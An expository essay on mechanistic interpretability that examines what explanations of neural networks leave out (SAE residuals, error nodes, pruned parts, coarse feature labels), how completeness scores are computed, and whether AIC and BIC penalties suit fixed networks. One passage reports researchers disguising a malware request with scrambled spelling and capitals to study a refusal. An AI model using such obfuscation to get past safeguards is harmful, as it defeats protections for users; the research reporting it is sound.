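# How much may an explanation of a neural network leave unexplained? Completeness, size and model selection

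## What an explanation of a neural network leaves out

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a network can translate a sentence or play chess while the people who trained it do not know how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They produce explanations, which are simpler descriptions of a network's computation in which each part has a meaning.

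Every explanation of a neural network leaves something out. A researcher can usually account for more of what the network does by adding parts to the explanation, but this makes it longer, and an explanation as large as the network helps no one. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they choose between a simple curve that misses some data points and a complicated curve that passes through all of them. They call this choice model selection and have several rules for making it. Before asking whether those rules suit neural networks, we should specify what an explanation can omit.

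### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. These change from token to token, but the weights used to compute them are the same for every input.

Single neurons, which are single entries in the list of activations, rarely work as the parts an explanation names, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers usually explain this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few features are active at a time. A feature here is a direction in activation space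 (a fixed pattern across many neurons) that researchers hope carries one meaning.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the design they used on Google's Gemma 3 language models. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and returns a much longer list f(x), with one entry per feature and almost all entries zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the list and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation:

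f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are the SAE's weights, the columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. The length of the list is the dictionary size, and the average number of non-zero entries over many inputs is L0. In the Gemma Scope 2 release, the dictionary size ranges from about 16,000 to about a million and L0 from 10 to 150, so the SAE describes each activation with at most a few hundred of its features.

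In its simplest form, training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher chooses.

A small example shows what λ does. Suppose activations have two entries, the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation to describe is (3.1, 3.9). The first two features, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, reproduce it exactly, and the loss is 2λ. The third feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3.0, 4.0), which is off by 0.1 in each entry, and the loss is 0.02 + λ. The one-feature description has the lower loss if λ is above 0.02, and the exact description does if λ is below 0.02, so the activation alone doesn't determine which description is better.

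### Four kinds of unexplained component

An unexplained component is anything the network uses that an explanation leaves as a residual, leaves without a meaning, or drops. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can often decode information from a network's activations that plays no part in producing the behaviour. Leaving out such information doesn't make an explanation of the behaviour less complete.

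The residual is the numerical difference between what the network computes and what the explanation reconstructs. For an SAE it is x − x̂, which in the example above is (0.1, −0.1). Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this error can be predicted from the activation, using SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from activations to SAE errors on 150,000 examples and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. If the error were unrelated to the activation, the map could not have predicted it. They also found that larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The residual therefore has structure, and some of it is probably content that the SAE has failed to learn, although the experiment does not show what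 that content means.

Other components appear in the explanation but have no known meaning. Suppose a researcher switches off one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and the model stops copying a name correctly. The head belongs in the explanation, but what it does is still unknown. Hu and colleagues treat inferring what a part does as a separate step from showing that it matters, and they take a warning from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Someone who had done only the first experiment might have concluded that the birds could not sing properly without the region. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) splits the field's work into two phases: finding a minimal set of parts responsible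 for a behaviour (a circuit), and then giving each part a meaning. A study that stops after the first phase does not explain what any of the parts do. Some circuit graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for the residual and have no interpretation by design.

An explanation also leaves out parts of the network that the researcher pruned or that lay outside the scope of the study. If 12 attention heads out of 100 are enough to restore most of the name-copying, a researcher may delete the other 88 from the diagram, along with whatever small contribution they made. Omission by scope is easier to overlook because no one decides to delete anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. The network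 could refuse all along, but the pretraining text did little to make the first set of SAEs represent that ability. Omission by scope is also very common, since according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), current work is limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

Finally, a part's label may be too coarse for what the part does. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used test sentences to check a feature in the language model Qwen3-4b whose published label described English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responded to "can't" but stayed at zero for "won't" and "don't". The label reasonably summarizes the examples behind it, but it makes false predictions about most of the words it covers. Similarly, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that features miss content in Serbian more often when the text is in Cyrillic than when the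 same text is in Latin letters. In such cases, the explanation leaves out the difference between what the label covers and what the feature does.

It is hard to say how common coarse labels are. Han and colleagues scored labels by whether new text written to fit a label would activate the feature. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, the standard labels scored 0.09 out of 1, and labels that had gone through repeated testing scored 0.28. Even the improved labels left a lot unexplained, though the exact figures deserve little weight because the study sampled only ten features per layer.

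The four kinds should be kept apart because a remedy for one may not help with another. A larger dictionary generally shrinks the residual, but when *FADE* (2025) compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same model, the labels fit the features no better in the larger SAE.

All four differ from free parameters, which are numbers that an explanation must specify and that could have been different. For example, the stiffness of a spring is a free parameter in the law that relates the spring's force to its length. Someone has to measure it, but it isn't mysterious. Similarly, an explanation might claim that a feature for France raises the score of the token "Paris" by 2.3 per unit of activation. The 2.3 makes the explanation slightly longer but leaves nothing unexplained. A pruned attention head, however, adds no parameters to the explanation and is still unexplained. The difference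 will matter for AIC and BIC, the best-known penalties in statistics, because they penalize free parameters.

### Completeness, size and honesty

Completeness is the share of a network's behaviour or computation that the explained parts account for, on a stated measure. One common measure comes from an experiment called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a clean input, where the behaviour occurs, and on a corrupted input, where it does not. Then the researcher copies the activations of the chosen parts from the clean run into the corrupted run and looks at how much of the behaviour returns. With m for a score of the behaviour, Zhao defines the normalised patch score as

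ρ = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If the score is 4 on the clean input, 0 on the corrupted input and 3 after patching, the parts recover 75% of the behaviour. This ratio cannot always be interpreted as a share, because it can exceed 1 or fall below 0 when the copied activations interact with the rest of the network.

The definition needs the words "on a stated measure" because the same SAE can look good on one measure and poor on another. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. Relative to setting those activations to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. But the modified GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues explain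 that setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

A measure can also be based on outputs alone or on internal steps as well. A lookup table and the schoolbook method of addition give the same sums, so either one completely explains an adding machine's outputs, but at most one describes how the machine works. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness, and they take the second to be the field's goal.

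The size of an explanation is the number of parts, parameters or bits needed to state it. Explanations can rank differently depending on the unit, and some units are easy to game. Gao and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an unlimited dictionary that gives every possible activation its own feature. Only one feature is active at a time, so its L0 is 1, and its residual is zero. Both scores are perfect, but the SAE is useless as an explanation. The problem shows up only when the measure of size includes the dictionary.

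Counting the unexplained parts is a poor way to measure how much an explanation leaves out. Suppose one explanation of a behaviour omits a single part that carries 30% of the effect, and another omits fifty parts that carry 0.1% each, or 5% in total. The first omits fewer parts but misses six times as much of the effect. The count also depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts. Grouping the fifty small parts under the heading "other" reduces the count to one without explaining anything more.

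Shares of the effect are a better guide, but they can mislead in two ways. First, adding them up assumes that the parts act independently, and often they do not. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss. If two heads can each do the whole job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each appears to carry 0% of the effect. Second, a part that carries 0.1% of the effect on average might carry all of it on one input in a thousand. Zhao makes this point about safety, arguing that an explanation of average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

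An honest author states what an explanation omits and how much. This is easy for a residual, which anyone can compute, and for a pruned part it requires only good records. Coarse labels are harder because nobody knows that a label fails on a word such as "won't" until someone tests it, so the author has to test a sample of labels and report the failure rate. Authors can state limits of scope ("English text only, one layer") but can seldom measure what those limits leave out. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, among the open problems.

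An explanation can be honest in this sense no matter how much it leaves out. One that covers 5% of a behaviour and lists the other 95% as unexplained is still honest, but it may be useless.

### Two forms of the selection problem

If honesty does not tell a researcher when to stop, some rule has to weigh what is missing against what it would cost to include it. Write misfit(E) for the amount that an explanation E fails to account for. The first form of the rule is to choose the explanation that minimises

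misfit(E) + λ × size(E)

Here λ is the penalty: the reduction in misfit that one more unit of size must buy to be worth having. The SAE's training loss has this form. The second form sets a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable misfit, and minimises

size(E), subject to misfit(E) ≤ ε

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to choose an explanation. One is to minimize the total description length in bits. The other is to fix how faithful the explanation must be and then look for the shortest one that qualifies. They prefer the second because a network, unlike a set of noisy measurements, is known exactly.

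The two forms are close relatives but not equivalent. Suppose a researcher has three candidate explanations of one behaviour:

| Explanation | Parts | Effect left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% |
| B | 20 | 30% |
| C | 30 | 5% |

The penalty λ is measured in percentage points per part. At λ = 1.7 the totals are 57 for A, 64 for B and 56 for C, so C wins. At λ = 1.8 they are 58, 66 and 59, so A wins. No penalty selects B, because whenever B's extra parts give it a lower total than A, C's total is lower still. A tolerance of 35% does select B. Any explanation that wins under some penalty, however, also wins, ties aside, under a tolerance equal to its own misfit.

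Raising the penalty λ from 1.7 to 1.8 cuts the recommended explanation from thirty parts to ten, and nothing in the table favours either value. Gauderis and colleagues also leave the tolerance ε to the user. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that the measure of precision is a choice too, and that both choices depend on what the interpreter wants the explanation for. Statisticians have usually looked for a principled way to choose. AIC and BIC each come with an argument for a particular penalty, and description length puts misfit and size in the same unit, so no exchange rate is needed. If one of those arguments holds for a trained network, the penalty has a principled value. Otherwise the researcher has to set both λ and ε, and two honest researchers with the same network can settle on very different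 explanations.

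## How unexplained parts are counted in circuits and weights

Researchers have tested what circuit explanations leave out since at least 2022, when Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They scored it by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", averaged over many such sentences. To test the circuit alone, they ablated the rest of the model, meaning they overwrote its activations with uninformative values.

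In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván write out the three tests that Wang and colleagues proposed. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, F the score, and C∖K the circuit without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts taken from the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit there is a set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the score a lot.

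The completeness test can find backups. Suppose head B1 does a job and head B2 takes over only when B1 is missing. A circuit that includes B1 but not B2 passes the faithfulness test. But if a researcher removes B1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still does the job using B2, and this difference shows that the circuit is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the connections in a circuit as logic gates and finds that OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough, typically link backup paths for the same function.

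The tests set no threshold for "small", so each user has to choose a tolerance. The results also depend on the type of ablation. If some part of the model always outputs the same non-zero value, replacing that value with zero can ruin the score, whereas replacing it with the value from another sentence changes nothing. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the figure rises to almost 150% when the ablation cuts the connections between heads instead of the heads themselves. Scores also vary a lot around these averages, and few individual sentences come close to 100%.

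Minimality depends on how the researcher divides the model into parts. Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one part, A, does the whole task, while two others add +1 and −1 to the output and cancel out. The circuit with all three parts passes all three tests, because removing either of the cancelling parts alone ruins the output, but the circuit with only A also passes. If the researcher treats the cancelling pair as a single part, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, although the computation is the same.

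### Replacement models and error nodes

Attention heads are large and often do several jobs, so many researchers now build circuits out of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs, which show how features lead from the words of one prompt to the model's next token. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small 18-layer research model.

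Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model normally has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues swap the MLPs for a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer n is

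ŷ_n = W_(1→n) a_1 + W_(2→n) a_2 + … + W_(n→n) a_n

A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term. Replacing the true MLP output y with ŷ at every layer gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model.

The replacement is far from exact. For the small model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. Errors in early layers also feed into later ones. On a test set without the easiest tokens, the small model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time.

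An explanation of the replacement model might therefore explain the wrong computation. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference y − ŷ at every layer and token, and add these differences back as constants. They also hold the attention patterns (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier token) and some scaling factors at their original values. Because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Each recorded difference becomes an error node in the graph, which sends input to other nodes but receives none.

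The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder whose features never activated would also match exactly, because the error nodes would then carry the whole output of every MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds for only one input, because the error terms are specific to that input. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations of both models in the same way, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew considerably over further layers.

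### The completeness and replacement scores

Error nodes are always present, so Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the computation passes through them. To do this, they calculate two scores from the strengths of the paths through the graph.

Every edge has a weight, which is the amount the source node adds to the target node's input. They take the absolute value of each weight and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the strength of that path, so A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other node is then

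B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts in the words of the prompt. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node. The path from the word to the output has strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.4. The other 0.6 starts in error nodes. For the completeness score, the output has weight 1 and a non-error share of 0.8, and the feature has weight 0.8 and a non-error share of 0.5. The weighted average is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because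 it counts the whole link from the feature to the output as explained, even though half of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the small model completes with "telephone", using transcoders with 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

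The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have almost equal completeness scores, but the cross-layer one has a much higher replacement score, so a researcher who reported only completeness would miss most of the difference between them. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement. On another prompt, the average path from a word to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives each step, about 40% survives 3.7 steps. These figures are close to the observed replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

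A result from one prompt is weak evidence, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts drawn from ordinary pretraining text. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders again brought the biggest improvement. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score means that roughly a fifth of the influence on the output still starts in error nodes, even in these two small models. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who used different models and prompts.

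Some recent graphs have no error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only token embeddings, active features and output logits as nodes. Without error nodes, both scores would equal 1 however poor the transcoder was. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which compares a reasoning model with its base model, also omits error nodes, but with better justification. It explains text that the replacement itself produced, so there is no mismatch to record, and it states that explaining the original model's text would require error nodes.

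### The implied price of a node

Even a graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and then do the same for edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. When they score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors, so the completeness score accounts for both the residual and the pruned parts.

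For one prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym, they report the number of nodes and the completeness score at four thresholds. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is the gain in completeness since the row above divided by the number of nodes added.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
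| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The column shows what penalty per node would justify each graph. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, or about 0.0043 per added node. Going from 55 to 137 raises it by another 0.13, or about 0.0016 per added node. The 55-node graph is therefore the best of the four only if the minimum gain required per node is between about 0.0016 and 0.0043. If the minimum is 0.001, the 137-node graph is best, and if it is 0.005, the 27-node graph is best.

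These size penalties come from a single prompt and from scores rounded to two decimals. Their range is wide partly because the table has only four graphs, and intermediate sizes would probably narrow it. The paper gives no argument for any penalty within the range. Its pruning rule instead sets a tolerance, keeping the smallest set of nodes that misses no more than 20% of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they made it by hand to keep the important paths and a manageable graph size.

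Like L0, the number of nodes doesn't reflect the size of the dictionary. It also doesn't measure how many ideas a reader has to grasp, because Ameisen and colleagues then merge similar features by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym example, they combine three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because it matters there only that the word starts with D.

### What the scores do not count

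The scores don't account for attention patterns. The local replacement model holds these constant, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, which Haiku answers correctly with (B), 1945. In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". Nothing explains how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Attention patterns are not nodes, so they are not counted as error nodes either, and a graph could have a perfect score while omitting the step that a reader wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless".

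By default, the graph also leaves out features that were inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made up an answer, one may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

Error nodes at least appear in the scores, but an average score can hide the cases where they matter most. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but could not trace where those features came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike typical text that the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity badly.

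The scores also treat every feature as explained, whether or not anyone knows what it means. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for image generators, notes that how useful such a graph is depends on its features matching meaningful concepts. Ameisen and colleagues write that their labels are typically much too coarse. Even for two-digit addition, where they could check every possible input, they had mislabelled features from example texts. One feature that seemed to stand for sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

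The explanation that most readers see is a simplified diagram with a handful of boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams cover, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". They acknowledge that the diagrams are partial. A completeness score of 0.70 therefore describes the graph with 55 nodes, not the simplified diagram drawn from it.

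### Decomposing the weights

The residual in an attribution graph consists of activations, so it has to be computed afresh for every prompt. A different family of methods avoids this by decomposing the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. Training pushes the components towards three goals:

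- Faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Faithfulness here is stricter than in the tests of Wang and colleagues. Components that sum to the original weights necessarily reproduce the network's behaviour when all of them are present, but a set of parts can reproduce that behaviour with weights quite different from the original ones.

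APD took a lot of compute because each component was as large as the whole network. It also required the researcher to guess in advance how many components an input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed SPD, which takes less compute. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A second network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, so a subcomponent can be rated unimportant only if changing its strength doesn't change the output.

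Both papers studied toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a small but real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combinations of ablations instead of relying on random ones. VPD found 9,972 subcomponents in regular use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token.

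The subcomponents never add up to the weights perfectly, so VPD has an explicit entry for the remainder. For each weight matrix W, the delta component is

Δ = W − (sum of all subcomponents of W)

With the delta components included, the sum is exact by definition, just as error nodes make an attribution graph exact. An attribution graph always includes its error nodes and needs them to produce the right output, whereas VPD fixes the causal importance of every delta component at zero, so training pushes the model to work without them. Another term in the training loss keeps the delta components small.

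Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the model predicts text without its delta components. They express the result partly as pretraining compute recovered, the measure by which GPT-4 with an SAE inserted scored 10%:

| What remains of the model | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no delta components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
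| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the delta components raises the loss by 0.01, and removing the subcomponents that the method classifies as unimportant for each token raises it by another 0.22. The remainder in the weights is therefore a poor guide to what the explanation leaves out, because most of the lost performance comes from subcomponents that the decomposition found but classified as unimportant. Comparing this loss with the GPT-4 result is unfair to VPD, because the GPT-4 result came from replacing a single layer, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer at once.

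Bushnaq and colleagues also did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. Only about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters lie outside those matrices.

### How VPD sets its penalties

The SPD paper says in a footnote that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can conflict, so the researchers "quantify how much we care about each property" and minimise a weighted sum of the losses. VPD has five such weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tune the minimality weight by trial and error and report that it is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

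A case study shows how much the size of an explanation can depend on such choices. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues produced two graphs of this prediction, one with 150 subcomponents and one with six. With everything outside the graph switched off, the small graph gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the model's own. When an optimiser could partly switch the omitted subcomponents back on in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005 for the small graph and to 0.443 for the large one. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer but are far from a full account of how the model reaches it.

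The small graph clearly failed, but the difference in size has two possible causes. Only the large graph had to withstand damaging ablations during pruning, and it also had a lower penalty on size (0.09, compared with 1.0 for the small graph). The case study does not show how many subcomponents would have remained if the penalties had been equal.

Penalties are hard to set partly because nobody knows what they should measure. Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the steps that turn an input into an output, but VPD shortens the description of the weights that each input uses, which they call "merely a proxy measure". Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which looks as simple as a matrix can be, yet they saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input matched the pattern the subcomponent detects or its opposite. To encourage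 such mixtures to split, they added a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often, but they chose its form largely by experiment. They state that a principled, general-purpose measure of a subcomponent's simplicity remains an open problem.

The same difficulty returns when they group subcomponents into larger components, which may span several weight matrices. Here they use minimum description length and look for the grouping with the lowest cost:

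cost = Σ s_i × (log₂ k + α r_i)

The sum runs over all k components, where s_i is the number of token positions at which component i matters and r_i is its rank, roughly the number of subcomponents in it. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to pick one component from a list of k. It favours merging, because a merged component needs one entry instead of two. The term α r_i discourages merging, because a reader then has to look at the whole merged component even where only half of it matters. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

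To choose α, Bushnaq and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. Take two subcomponents that each matter at s positions, and let c be the share of those positions that they have in common. Kept separate, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α). Merged, they matter at (2 − c)s positions and cost log₂ k + 2α at each. Merging is cheaper if

α < c / (1 − c) × (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 components, log₂ k is about 13.3, so setting α to 6.6 merges pairs that coincide more than half the time, while setting it to 60 merges only pairs that coincide more than 90% of the time. A researcher still has to choose α, but can do so by deciding how often two parts must work together to count as one mechanism, which is easier to think about. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not search carefully for the best α, since most subcomponents were interpretable without any grouping.

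They also suggest a way to avoid fixing one cut-off in advance. A future method could predict how much weight a reader must place on accuracy before each subcomponent is worth including, instead of labelling it important or not. A single decomposition would then give a range of explanations, from a rough sketch with a few subcomponents to a full account that recovers all of the model's performance.

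## What AIC and BIC penalise, and whether they apply to a fixed network

Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalties in VPD largely by trial and error. In AIC and BIC, a derivation sets the penalty instead. Both criteria compare statistical models, and a model in this sense is a family of probability distributions with k adjustable parameters. Statisticians fit it by choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and they call the resulting probability of the data the maximised likelihood, L. With n for the number of observations and ln for the natural logarithm, the criteria are

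AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

A better fit makes L larger, which lowers both scores, and the model with the lowest score is chosen. The criteria differ only in the penalty per parameter, which is 2 in AIC and ln n in BIC.

### Where the penalties come from

A model usually does better on the data used to fit it than on new data, because fitting adjusts its parameters partly to chance features of that data. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, describe AIC as an estimate of the loss on new data, calculated by adding a correction for this difference to the loss on the original data.

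A model with one parameter shows how large AIC's correction has to be. Suppose someone measures a quantity n times, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and estimates it by the average of the measurements. The squared distances from the measurements to the true value add up to n on average. The squared distances to the estimate add up to only n − 1 on average, because the estimate was fitted to these measurements. For n new measurements, the squared distances to the same estimate add up to n + 1 on average, because the estimate is slightly off the true value. The sum is therefore 2 lower on average for the old measurements than for new ones. With Gaussian noise, the sum of squares equals −2 ln L plus a constant, so adding 2 to −2 ln L corrects for this difference. In large samples, and for well-behaved models, each further parameter adds another 2, which gives AIC's penalty of 2k.

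BIC instead approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how plausible each value was before anyone saw the data. A model that allows many parameter values can fit many different data sets, but most of those values will fit the actual data badly and lower the average.

Suppose a parameter could have been anywhere between 0 and 1, and 10,000 observations narrow it down to a range about 0.01 wide. Only a hundredth of the allowed values fit well, so the marginal likelihood is about L/100. On the scale of −2 ln L, dividing by 100 adds 9.2, which is ln 10,000. More generally, n observations narrow each parameter to a range proportional to 1/√n. With k parameters, the region that fits well has a volume proportional to n^(−k/2), and therefore

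−2 ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −2 ln L + k ln n

The prior plausibilities drop out of the approximation because their effect doesn't grow with n. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln n and AIC's is 2, so BIC is stricter from eight observations on (ln 7 is 1.95 and ln 8 is 2.08). BIC's penalty per parameter is 13.8 with a million observations and 20.7 with a billion.

### Finding the true model and predicting well

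Statisticians judge a criterion by how it performs as the amount of data grows. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the best candidate approaches 1. When one of the candidates is true, the best candidate usually means the smallest true model. A criterion is asymptotically efficient if the model it selects eventually predicts as well as the best candidate, even if it is a different model.

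AIC is not consistent. Suppose the candidates include the true model and a copy of it with one useless extra parameter. Fitting the extra parameter always improves 2 ln L a little by chance, and in about 16% of samples the improvement exceeds AIC's penalty of 2, however large the sample is. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and with a million observations the improvement exceeds it in only about one in 5,000 samples.

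The same strictness is a disadvantage when no candidate is true. Every additional parameter may then capture a small but real effect, and BIC leaves out effects that would improve predictions. Ding and colleagues demonstrated both cases with simulated series of 500 values. They fitted autoregressive models, which predict each value from the previous k values, with k up to 15. Efficiency in the table is the best candidate's prediction loss divided by the selected model's loss, after subtracting the noise that no model can predict.

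| True process | Average k chosen by AIC | Efficiency of AIC | Average k chosen by BIC | Efficiency of BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, k = 3 | 3.95 | 0.78 | 3.01 | 0.99 |
| Not autoregressive for any finite k | 9.34 | 0.77 | 5.39 | 0.56 |
| Autoregressive, k = 10 | 6.99 | 0.71 | 4.02 | 0.55 |

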